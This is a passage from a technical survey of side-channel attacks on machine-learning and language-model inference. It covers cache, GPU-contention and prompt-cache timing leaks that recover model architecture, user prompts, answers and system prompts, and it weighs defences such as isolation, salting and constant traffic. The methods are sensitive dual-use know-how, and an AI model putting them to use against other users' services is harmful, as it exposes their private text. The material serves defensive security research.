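Changes to the multiplication library don't help much either. Yan and colleagues considered multiplying without blocks, but this would be far too slow. They also considered simplifying the copying step that exposes n, but this would only slightly hinder the attacker. Making the matrices smaller hides the exact sizes of layers that fall below the threshold of two blocks, but the sizes of large layers can still be recovered.

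Compiler settings can accidentally cause or prevent the leak of weights. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Spielman and colleagues found that ReLU was safe at the default setting in a version of TensorFlow for small devices. With compiler optimisation turned off, the program ran different code for positive and negative numbers, which exposed their sign.

PyTorch's softmax function was safe only if the processor reported that it supports certain fast instructions. Inside an enclave, the operator typically supplies that report and can falsify it. PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked either way, while the standard CPU version of TensorFlow passed all the tests. The researchers recommend writing code that runs the same instructions whatever the secret values are, as cryptographers already do. Developers then have to check the compiled program, because a compiler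 can reintroduce branches that depend on those values.

Another defence is to stop the attacker from observing the victim's cache use instead of disguising it. Against Prime+Probe, Yan and colleagues suggest Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which can reserve part of the last-level cache for each program. The attacker's data and the victim's then no longer push each other out, but each program has less cache to use.

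## What memory accesses reveal about the user's input

The attacks on a model's architecture work because the model performs the same operations for every request. To learn a user's input, however, an attacker needs something measurable that changes with the input, which can be an address the program reads, a branch it takes, or the duration of a step. If all three stay the same for every input of a given length, a co-located attacker watching the caches learns nothing about what the user typed, however long they watch.

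Duy and colleagues note that linear operations, such as matrix multiplication, make up most of a neural network's computation. A matrix multiplication normally reads every weight in a fixed order, whatever the input, so its memory accesses don't reveal the input. Duy and colleagues list two exceptions, ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of an image. If a programmer writes max-pooling as a loop that saves a number only when it exceeds the previous best, the pattern of saves depends on the image. The Privado attack inferred the output of a model inside an enclave from the model's memory accesses.

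Much bigger leaks come from table lookups and from skipping work that a particular input does not need, both of which language models do.

### One row for each token

A language model first turns each token number into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The model has a table W with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the embedding of token t is row W[t]. Mathematically, looking up this row is the same as multiplying a list with a 1 in position t and zeros everywhere else by W. A program that did the full multiplication would read the whole table every time, so its memory accesses would not reveal the token, but nearly all of its multiplications would be by zero. Software therefore reads only the row it needs, and the address of that row identifies the token.

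If each row of the embedding table holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, row t starts 8,192 × t bytes into the table, so a read at byte 8,192,000 means the input contains token 1,000. Each row fills 128 cache lines, and an attacker needs to watch only one of them. Most vendors publish the list that matches token numbers to text.

*I Know What You Said* describes an attack of this kind on models run on personal computers. The spy is an unprivileged program that never sends the model a prompt. It opens the model file for reading, and the operating system gives it the same physical memory pages that the victim's model is using. The spy can then run Flush+Reload on one cache line in each row of the embedding table. The attack works even when a GPU does the heavy arithmetic, as long as the CPU does the lookup.

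On a recent Intel processor, the standard version of Flush+Reload produced more than 5.6 million false hits per second. This happened because the spy kept a list of 32,768 addresses to check, and the processor loads data in advance when it finds addresses in a list. Storing each row's distance from the start of the table instead of its address avoided the problem.

The resulting trace still had gaps and false hits, but the timing of the lookups helped to identify them. The model feeds each new token of its answer back through the embedding table, so lookups came at a regular rate, about 100 per second on one test machine. A pause twice as long as usual suggests that the spy missed a token, and a hit between two expected lookups is probably noise. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on artificial traces with random errors, so that it could use both the timing and the meaning of the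 text to reconstruct the answer.

Prompts are harder to reconstruct than answers because the model looks up all their tokens almost at once, and the attacker sees them in scrambled order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look identical. A second fine-tuned model puts the words in order, using the reconstructed answer as a guide because answers often repeat part of the question.

Across five victim models, the reconstructed answers had an average character similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the reconstructed prompts had 82.7%. Character similarity here is 100% minus the edit distance, which is the percentage of characters that would have to change. The prompts averaged only 24 tokens. For prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, the similarity fell to between 32% and 34%, because the number of possible token orders grows quickly with length.

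Even the reconstructed prompts averaged 98.0% on similarity of meaning, but a high score is possible without cache data about the prompt. In a separate test, the second model received only the reconstructed answer, and the meaning score was still 91.5%, compared with 96.9% when the cache data was included. Character similarity dropped much further, from 76.2% to 55.2%. An attacker who has the answer can usually guess what the question was about, and the cache data mainly adds the user's actual words.

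### Reading the answer on its way out

Weiss and colleagues object that the embedding leak disappears when a model fits entirely in GPU memory, because the lookup then happens on the GPU. The tests in *I Know What You Said* suggest that this depends on the software. With a GPU in use and default settings, the attack worked on nine of ten local inference programs, and the tenth did its lookups on the GPU.

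The attack by Weiss and colleagues targets *detokenization*, in which the CPU turns each generated token number back into text, so it can recover answers but not prompts.

The text table lies in the victim's private memory, so Flush+Reload cannot monitor it. The spy instead uses Prime+Probe on the L1 data cache, the small 64-set cache closest to a core. The spy must run on the same physical core as the victim at the same time, which many processors allow through *simultaneous multithreading*.

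The spy also needs to know when to measure, so it runs Flush+Reload on the detokenizer's shared library code. In a test, this trigger caught 97.66% of 1.2 million calls with no false alarms. On the desktop test machine, the spy waited 8 microseconds after the trigger fired, then probed the cache for 15 microseconds.

A single measurement says very little about the token. If the table starts at a page boundary and each entry takes E bytes, the set that token r touches is

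set = ⌊(r × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋.

With 32-byte entries, token 1,000 falls in cache set 52, since 1,000 × 32 mod 4,096 = 3,328. Tokens 1,001 and 1,128 fall in the same set. About 500 tokens share each set in a vocabulary of 32,000, and about 2,000 do in a vocabulary of 128,000. A classifier that used one measurement at a time identified the right token less than 1% of the time.

A sequence of cache traces reveals much more than a single trace. Weiss and colleagues sorted tokens into 64 groups by their cache traces, then trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text. Predictive text on old phones worked similarly, usually identifying the word from the order of the keys even though each key had three or four letters.

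The spy must first learn the groups by sending its own prompts to the same running process. About 250 requests to repeat chosen words were enough, and took six minutes. Ordinary questions, which would look less suspicious, worked nearly as well, but the spy needed about 7,650 of them over three hours. The spy must learn the groups again whenever the model is restarted.

Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. For complete answers, the success rate was between 57% and 87% on general conversations and between 60% and 93% on medical ones, depending on the machine, the software and the victim model. The judging model sometimes accepted reconstructions with clear errors. In one, fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi", and the model apparently accepted it because the rest of the sentence was right.

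These figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers recorded traces for individual tokens and matched them to existing texts. When they ran a complete attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, they recovered the opening of an answer 30% of the time, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, the controlled test succeeded 38% of the time with the same victim model.

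### From a personal computer to a cloud host

Both attacks depend on conditions that are common on a personal computer. The table shows which of these conditions a co-located attacker could expect in a cloud.

| Condition | Attack that needs it | Separate virtual machines | Containers under one operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and victim share the model file in memory | Embedding | Not where the cloud keeps customers' pages separate | Yes, if both can open the same file |
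| The CPU looks up the embeddings | Embedding | Depends on the serving software | Depends on the serving software |
| Attacker and victim share library code in memory | Detokenization | Not where the cloud keeps customers' pages separate | Yes, if both load the same library file |
| Both run on one core at the same moment | Detokenization | Not on AWS | Possible unless the operator prevents it |
| Attacker can send prompts to the victim's process | Detokenization | Yes, if the service is open to the public | Yes, if the service is open to the public |

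Because clouds no longer merge identical memory pages across customers, neither attack works as it stands from one virtual machine against another.

Containers on a shared operating system are more exposed. The embedding attack worked against a model in a Docker container, with meaning scores above 96% for both prompts and answers. A provider that loads one copy of a popular public model for several customers' containers could create the shared memory the attack needs. The provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate copy, but this uses more memory. *I Know What You Said* found that, on a personal computer, loading the model without shared pages took 17% longer and running two or more copies used nearly a third more memory.

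A busy server would also make the signal harder to read, because it would process many users' tokens in one forward pass. A spy would see rows for several conversations together and would have to work out which belonged to whom. Neither team tested this.

### Work that the model skips

Even matrix multiplication leaks information about the input when software skips parts of it. In many language models, most neurons output zero for any given token, so the weights that would multiply those zeros don't affect the result. Some serving systems save time by not reading those weights, so which weights they read depends on the text.

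In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) exploited this shortcut in PowerInfer, a serving system. They tracked whether each of 100 neurons in the first layer was active, then tried likely next words until one produced the same pattern. The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases where 1 is a perfect match. Unlike a fellow tenant, their attacker controlled the host beneath a confidential virtual machine and could block the machine's memory pages to see which ones it used. The same accesses might show up in a shared cache, but Jo and colleagues did not test this.

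*Mixture-of-experts* models skip work by design. In each of their layers, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, the *experts*, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 such layers and uses 4 of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the choices across all layers could carry at most

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token.

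The real choices are less varied, and *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) puts the limit at 206 bits. That is still far more than is needed to pick one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088, which takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of text and the matching expert choices. Given only the choices for a new passage of 32 tokens, it identified 91.2% of the tokens correctly.

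Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had a complete record of which experts each token used. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how to get such a record. They found that during prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert received. During decoding, the attacker can see which experts each new token of the answer used. Nuriyev and Kulp's result is therefore more relevant to answers than to prompts, unless the attacker can read the provider's internal logs.

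An attacker can still infer a lot about a prompt from the counts. Ding and colleagues compared prompts about different illnesses on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts. The loads of 353 experts differed clearly between the common cold and haemophilia, but only 85 did between liver cancer and colon cancer. In complete attacks, they report success rates of 99.8% in inferring patients' private details from healthcare prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing answers.

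The attacker in these tests had more access than most tenants would get. On a CPU, the attacker had to share the victim's core and its copy of the model software. On a GPU, the attacker needed the same shared software and access to the performance counters, which record how heavily programs use the chip. Weiss and colleagues class the counters and the expert data as special resources that a default installation does not share.

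An attacker may not need to run a program on the machine if the model uses *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch. One user's tokens can then affect how another's are processed. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker whose text is in the same batch as a victim's can use this to extract the victim's prompt. The paper suggests randomising the batch order or the experts' capacity as defences.

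### Timing a processor's power switch

A spy can also learn what work a model skipped from the state of the hardware afterwards. Each core in recent Intel server processors has a matrix multiplication unit, called AMX, that powers down in stages when idle to save energy. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found that a multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 when it has been idle for a while. An unprivileged program that takes turns with the victim on the same core can time its own multiplication. If the multiplication is fast, the victim has used the unit recently.

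The researchers used this signal for *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They tested a 24-layer Transformer, the standard design for language models, with an *early exit* that let it stop after layer 12 if it was confident enough. The attacker submitted a record, checked how recently the model had used the matrix unit, and inferred whether it had stopped early. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an early stop suggested that the record was in the training data.

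The attack gave the right answer 81% of the time. It flagged 78% of the training records and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Its *advantage*, the difference between these two rates, was 62 percentage points. The share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were, the attack would flag 78 of them along with 1,584 others, so fewer than 5% of its positive results would be correct.

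Kalyanapu and colleagues also identified which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen, with 100% accuracy, but the model had only two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 16 or fewer. Accuracy fell to 82% when the experts differed by four layers, and to 46%, no better than guessing, when they differed by two. Large language models usually choose among many experts of the same size, so the 100% accuracy is weak evidence that the attack would work on them.

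In a third test, the attack detected early exits in a small image classifier with 99.72% accuracy, although the researchers had made both routes take about the same total time. Padding a program to take a constant time is therefore not enough if its routes leave the hardware in different states.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Keeping the unit on permanently would also stop the leak but would use up to 12% more power. Resetting it whenever the core switches programs increases power use and reduces speed by less than 2% at fewer than ten switches per second, but reduces speed by about 30% at a thousand switches per second. Few cloud customers take turns on a core, so the reset would be needed mainly on low-cost shared instances.

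### How much harm a leak does

Leaking exact text does the most damage, especially when the text contains a password or an access key. Passwords and keys are also hard to recover through a noisy channel, because the language models that repair the traces guess missing words from context, and a random string has no useful context. A reconstruction with a few wrong characters would still reveal the meaning of a medical question, but it would make a password unusable. However, Weiss and colleagues cite an attack by Adiletta and Sunar that partially recovered access keys from embedding lookups, on a machine with an unusual memory configuration.

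A class label contains much less information than the full input, but it may be the only thing the user needs to keep secret. Learning that a network classified an image as a handwritten 7 does little harm, but if the network sorts scans into healthy and cancerous, the label reveals the diagnosis. Learning whether someone's data was used for training can be just as sensitive if everyone in the training data had the same disease. With video, memory accesses can expose the outlines of objects in a frame.

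Length is the least informative of the three but the easiest to observe, and a sequence of lengths can be enough to identify a prompt's topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of prompts to 28 language models from the sizes and timing of encrypted data packets, often with near-perfect accuracy. Their attacker only watched the network and shared no hardware with the victim, so isolating tenants from each other would not have stopped the attack.

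## Contention on shared GPUs and the limits of partitioning them

A provider that divides a GPU among several tenants can offer to stop other tenants from reading a tenant's memory, slowing its work, or inferring what it is doing. Providing one of these protections does not ensure the others. All the usual ways of sharing a GPU aim to keep memory private, but few prevent slowdowns, and none reliably stops one tenant from inferring another's activity.

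### Turns, checks and partitions

The simplest way to share a GPU is *time-sharing*, in which the GPU runs one tenant's program for a moment and then switches to another's. As Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guardian*, this protects memory because only one program's memory is active at a time, and the GPU discards the previous program's address translations at each switch. The switches take time, though, and a program too small to fill the GPU leaves part of it idle throughout its turn.

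Time-sharing a GPU doesn't hide one user's activity from another. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) described attacks that spied on web browsing, user activity and neural networks, and *Leaky DNN* (2020) described one that stole a model using information that leaks when a GPU switches between programs. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite both among the early attacks in their paper *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*.

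NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids the switches by running several programs at once. Pavlidakis and colleagues say it provides memory protection, while Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, say it lacks the separate address spaces of true virtualisation. Both groups conclude that it is unsuitable for tenants who do not trust each other. Pavlidakis and colleagues found that when one program tried to use an illegal address, MPS shut down and all the other programs were terminated too.

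Their own system, Guardian, also runs programs at the same time, but checks every access to the GPU's main memory. It gives each tenant one continuous block of memory whose size is a power of two, and it adds two instructions to each read or write in the tenant's GPU code. In effect, these compute

safe address = start of block + (address mod size of block).

If a tenant's block has 16 units and starts at unit 32, Guardian redirects an attempt to reach unit 50, in a neighbour's block, to unit 34, in the tenant's own. The faulty program may produce nonsense, but it cannot damage anyone else's data. Guardian slowed programs built on the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch by 4% to 12%, but co-located programs finished in 37% less time than under time-sharing. It controls which addresses a program can reach, not how long the accesses take. Contention, side channels and denial of service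 are explicitly outside its scope.

MIG divides the GPU's hardware into partitions, each of which Wang and Oswald describe as a separate GPU with its own computing cores, memory and cache. This removes most of the competition between tenants but makes sharing less flexible. Partitions come in preset sizes, and changing them requires resetting the whole GPU, so one tenant cannot use what another leaves idle.

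| Way of sharing | Keeps memory private | Prevents slowdowns | Prevents sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Yes | No, because tenants wait for each other's turns | No |
| MPS | Disputed | No | No |
| Guardian | Yes, for the main kinds of GPU memory | No | No |
| MIG | Yes | Mostly | Only in part |

### Slowing a neighbour on the same core

Under MPS, two tenants can run on the same GPU core. Each core has a *load/store unit* that handles almost all of its memory accesses. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) timed this unit on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100.

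GPU threads run in groups of 32, called *warps*, and one load instruction can fetch a different address for each thread. The core's fast memory has 32 banks, and requests for different words in the same bank have to wait for each other. Four lookup units also check whether the requested cache lines are present. For a load of four bytes per thread that finds its data in the core's cache, the A100 and H100 take

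cycles = 32 + (T − 1) + 2(b − 1),

where T is the number of lines that the busiest lookup unit has to check, and b is the number of different words requested from the busiest bank. A load of 32 neighbouring numbers takes 32 cycles. If the numbers lie in 32 different lines that all fall to one lookup unit, and all in one bank, the load takes 32 + 31 + 62 = 125 cycles.

Loads from two tenants also delay each other in these units, which allows a fast covert channel. Han and Talbot sent 44 megabits per second, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong, using a sender and a receiver on each of the H100's 132 cores.

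An attacker can also use contention to slow a victim's program. On the A100 and H100, a warp that always has another load ready can limit a warp that started later on the same quarter of the core to about one load every 32,768 cycles. A GPU program finishes only when its last part does, so one attacking warp on one core made a matrix multiplication up to 750 times slower on the A100 and 563 times slower on the H100. The attacker needs no special privileges, but their program has to be running before the victim's.

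Inference consists mostly of such multiplications, so the slowdown attack is a serious threat to a service that shares cores with strangers. It is less clear what the attacker could learn. Han and Talbot recovered a complete encryption key through the load/store unit, but they timed the encryption program directly, not from a neighbour's program, and they did not try to extract anything from a neural network. MIG stops the slowdown attack by giving each tenant separate cores.

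### What MIG leaves undivided

MIG divides a GPU's cores, caches and memory, but not all of its smaller parts. *Veiled Pathways* describes channels between partitions that use changes in the memory's clock frequency and the units that encode and decode video. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues attack the divided cache itself, using instructions that control the order of memory accesses. They point out that MIG also underlies NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is meant to protect tenants even from the machine's operator.

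The PAGE404 attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues uses the way the GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU, moves pages from CPU memory to GPU memory. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so hardware counters track how often it reads each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the page the GPU read last into GPU memory.

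The researchers tested whether tenants in separate MIG partitions compete for these counters. One program read a page 254 times and paused while a second program, in another partition, read other pages. The first program then made its last two reads. The page moved to the GPU if its counter had survived, and stayed where it was if the second program's pages had taken the counter over. The counter was usually lost once the second program had read about 360 to 380 pages, and putting the programs in separate partitions made no difference. Later tests put the number of counters at 256. The page count had given too high an estimate because each counter covers two megabytes, so some pages shared a counter.

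Two cooperating tenants can use the counters to communicate. The receiver reads a page almost 256 times, waits, and then makes the remaining reads. During the wait, the sender evicts the receiver's counter to send a 1 or does nothing to send a 0. In an experiment, this method sent about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%.

A spy can also watch the counters to identify what a victim is running. In a test of ten benchmark programs, the spy identified the right one about 94% of the time. However, the researchers had altered these programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would not use the counters and should not leak this way.

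The delays in the shared driver are a separate leak, which does not depend on where the victim's data is. They arise because the driver moves pages one after another and does other work for both tenants. The spy used these delays to identify, with 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models the victim was running. When the researchers trained the spy's classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so a spy who arrives after the service has started may learn much less.

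The spy also estimated the combined length of prompt and answer with an average error of 4.6 tokens. This test used 20 short prompts on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, which processed one request at a time. As with the cache attacks on tokens, one user's request would be much harder to pick out on a busy server.

NVIDIA replied that the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers answered that the attack does not need a shared link, because the tenants already compete in the driver and in memory management, and their experiments support this. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse. The spy learns which model is running and roughly how much text it handles, but not the text itself. A company may still want to keep both facts secret. The researchers also outline a finer attack that would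 count a victim's reads of a two-megabyte region to within 5%, but they have not tried it on a neural network.

A separate driver for each tenant might remove the delays, if NVIDIA supported this on the GH200, but the software coordinating the drivers could then become a new point of contention. To stop the leak through the counters, NVIDIA would have to divide them among the partitions as well.

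### Separate GPUs that share the host's memory

A tenant who rents a whole GPU avoids contention inside it, but the GPU still uses the host's main memory. When the GPU writes to main memory, a component called the IOMMU translates the addresses, using tables also stored there. The data and the table lookups pass through a *memory controller* that may also serve other tenants' GPUs. In the attack by Song and colleagues, the spy's program on one GPU repeatedly reads its own area of main memory and times the reads. The reads take longer when a victim on another GPU is writing to many different pages.

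The delay in the spy's reads depends more on how many pages the victim writes to than on how much data it writes. When the victim wrote 4 gigabytes per second across a large area of memory, the spy's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer, but writing at the same rate to a small area hardly affected them. The delay disappeared when the researchers turned off address translation and returned when they turned it back on, which suggests that the table lookups cause it. The victim and spy also had to share a memory controller. On a server with two processors, a victim on the same controller as the spy added 336 nanoseconds to the normal read time of 845 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3.

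As a covert channel, this carried 20 bits per second with almost no errors. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a channel between GPUs over NVLink that carried 70,590 bits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. The slower channel is useful to an attacker because it works between GPUs without an NVLink connection.

Even a slow channel can show when a model starts and finishes an answer, which indicates the answer's length because longer answers take more time. Song and colleagues tested this on five language models. In runs where the spy could tell where one request ended and the next began, it ranked answers by length with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for every model, where 1 means exactly the right order. On the three larger models, the spy could separate requests in six of nine runs. It also needed gaps of about two seconds between requests, and the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80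 when answer length was left to the model.

An unusually short answer may mean that the model refused the request. For the smallest model, a version of Qwen2.5, the spy's success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers averaged 0.955, which gives an advantage of 2 × 0.955 − 1 = 0.91, or 91 percentage points. For a larger version of Qwen2.5, the advantage was 30 points in one run and 64 in another, and a third run failed. The attack could not detect refusals by Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

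The victims in these tests kept part of the model in the host's memory, so their GPUs constantly exchanged data with it. The researchers also tested a more typical production set-up, vLLM with the caching software LMCache, which writes to host memory in short bursts, and found no leak in any of four configurations. In a separate test, they found no measurable leak when the victim wrote less than about 2 gigabytes per second on average. A model that fits in its own GPU's memory is therefore probably a poor target.

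Putting the tenants on different memory controllers removed nearly all the signal. A victim who cannot choose their controller can instead keep writing to a constant 256 megabytes of memory, whether or not the work requires it. Against this defence, even a spy who had retrained to overcome it did no better than guessing. The researchers did not measure the overhead of either defence on a working service.

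### Recognising layers by their memory traffic

Memory traffic can also reveal a model's architecture. A chip built for neural networks often has too little internal memory to hold all the weights, so it loads them in pieces called tiles. The best size and number of tiles depend on the layer's dimensions, so different layers produce different bursts of traffic. Encryption can hide the data and even the addresses, but not how much data moves or when.

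Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, recorded these bursts on an experimental chip running six image models. When they knew where each layer began and ended, they could identify its type with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 82.6% from its running time alone. Their success at detecting these boundaries varied by model. All the boundaries they detected in VGG-16 were real, but only a third of those they detected in ResNet-50 were.

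The attacker in this case was a dishonest hypervisor with privileged access, which read a traffic counter on the chip 250,000 times per second. Another tenant would have to infer the victim's traffic from drops in its own bandwidth. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is possible but did not demonstrate it.

### The cost of constant traffic

One defence is to make the traffic look the same whatever the model is doing. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a chip that splits its transfers into pieces of equal size and sends one each time a timer runs out. The chip sends a fake request when the model needs no data, and the model has to wait when it needs more than the fixed rate allows. SESAME also gives each tenant separate queues, internal memory and arithmetic units, and clears private data from the internal memory before another tenant can use it.

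With constant traffic, an attacker had to accept about 9,000 false alarms for each real boundary to find every layer boundary in VGG-16. The introduction to *SESAME* gives a slowdown of 3.96% to 29.2%, depending on what is secret and how tenants share the chip, but the paper's results go up to 34.87%. These figures include the slowdown from encrypting data in memory. In the 2021 paper, Banerjee and colleagues report that a fixed rate of 200 megabytes per second slowed inference by 14.6% on average and 19.3% at worst. Both prototypes ran on a small programmable chip, so the slowdown on a data-centre GPU could be quite different.

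The operator has to choose between wasting bandwidth and delaying the work. Suppose a model spends half its time in layers that need 300 megabytes per second and half in layers that need 100. At a fixed rate of 300 there is no delay, but a third of the traffic is fake. At a fixed rate of 200, the first group of layers takes 50% longer, so inference takes 25% longer overall, and a fifth of the traffic is still fake.

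Constant traffic therefore reduces the savings that led providers to share hardware. Sharing is efficient because one tenant can use capacity that another does not need at that moment, but a tenant who can borrow idle capacity can also detect when the other tenant starts using it. Fake requests prevent this by keeping the capacity occupied, and fixed MIG partitions do so by reserving it for one tenant.

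To limit overhead, SESAME shapes traffic only when the model is secret. This suits image models that do the same work for every picture. A language model's traffic also depends on the length of the text, so a user's prompt may need this protection even when the model is public. A constant traffic rate also does not hide when the work ends, so SESAME rounds the running time up to fixed slices. In a chat service, this would keep the hardware busy after the answer is finished.

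## Shared prompt caches in language model services

Many serving engines keep the results of processing one user's prompt and reuse them when another user's prompt begins with the same text. The second user then gets a faster answer and can infer from the speed that someone else recently sent that text.

### How a cached prefix saves time

The KV cache holds two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. In the usual design for chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the ones before it. Two prompts that share their first 2,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. With *prefix caching*, the engine keeps these numbers after the first request finishes, so prefill for the second request can start at token 2,001.

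The match has to begin at the first token. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short string computed from the block's contents that in practice no other contents will produce. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the calculation as a chain, in which each hash also depends on the one before it:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

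A change in one block therefore changes the label of every later block. If the cache holds a 2,119-token text, a prompt that first differs from it at token 1,990 can still reuse 124 blocks, while one that first differs at token 5 can reuse none. SGLang, another open-source engine, stores prefixes in a tree and can match them token by token.

Caching shortens prefill, so the user waits less time for the first token. Addagada measured this on an A100 GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to process the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was in the cache. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between cached and uncached times widens with longer prefixes and larger models and narrows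 on faster GPUs. On a busy server, queueing time can hide the gap altogether.

### Guessing prompts by their speed

The first published attack stole a *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a company puts before its users' questions. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, attacked a chatbot on a local network that used SGLang. The attacker sent the chatbot an ordinary question, which put the system prompt in the cache, and then sent SGLang guesses at how the prompt began. A correct guess matched more of the cache and got a faster response, so the attacker could recover the prompt one token at a time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report an average of 112.72 queries per token, with a language model proposing likely continuations.

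Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, doubt that the attack would work against a real service. The experiment ran without internet delays, and the attacker knew what kind of prompt to expect. The experiment also cleared the cache between measurements, which an attacker normally cannot do. Sending a guess puts it in the cache, so a second measurement may be fast only because of the first.

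PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, relies on the order in which answers return rather than on small time differences. It exploits engines that serve the waiting request with the longest cached match first. According to Sun and Xiao, the attacker sends candidate prompts together with dummy requests. If a candidate is answered ahead of its turn, it has matched text in the cache.

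In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reproduced both kinds of attack on an undefended SGLang server. The timing attack by Song, Pang and colleagues identified the right token among 467 candidates 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 6.2% of the time on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. OptiLeak, a later attack based on the order of answers, recovered between 67.6% and 81.8% of the sensitive tokens, depending on the model. The server handled one request at a time and matched single tokens, both of which help the attacker.

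Matching in blocks of 16 tokens makes it much harder to reconstruct free text, because the attacker has to guess a whole block before seeing any effect. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. Addagada points out that this gives little protection to prompts built from a template. If an attacker knows every word of a bank's prompt except an eight-digit account number, only 10⁸ possibilities remain, and checking one number takes a single request. Such a check is a *membership query*, a test of whether somebody recently sent an exact text the attacker has chosen. A hit on a prompt containing a patient's name would reveal that a clinic had recently dealt with that patient.

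### An audit of commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have put the same text in the cache. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the response. They also timed entirely new prompts for comparison, collecting 250 timings of each kind. They reported caching only if the probability of such a difference between the two sets of timings arising by chance was below one in 100 million. A test cost at most $8.44 on the chat services.

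"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

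A negative result in this audit is weak evidence that a service did not cache prompts, because Gu and colleagues could not detect cache hits from timing even on DeepSeek's service, which reported them in its responses. They also failed to reconstruct anyone's prompt, because they could not reliably detect a match that was one token longer. The audit showed that a stranger could test whether a given text had been sent to these services, at least if the text was long, but it did not show that a stranger could read unknown prompts.

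Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. The researchers name only OpenAI's embedding service as fixed. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. vLLM still shares its cache between users by default, but it gained an option to separate them after a public vulnerability notice in 2025.

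### Separate caches or hidden hits

These providers rely on *isolation*. The simplest way to isolate accounts is to mix an account-specific value, called a *salt*, into the hash of the first block. The same text sent from two accounts then gets different labels, so neither account matches the other's cache entries. The alternative is *hiding*, in which all accounts share a cache and the provider tries to make hits look like misses.

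A strict standard for both is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982. For a prompt cache, it requires that everything an attacker can observe has the same probability distribution whether or not another tenant has sent a given text. This covers the attacker's later requests, bills and error messages as well as the request that might hit the cache. Salting meets the standard between accounts, as long as the victim's behaviour doesn't reveal the text. It does not separate users within one account, and Sun and Xiao cite evidence that some resellers put their customers in a shared account.

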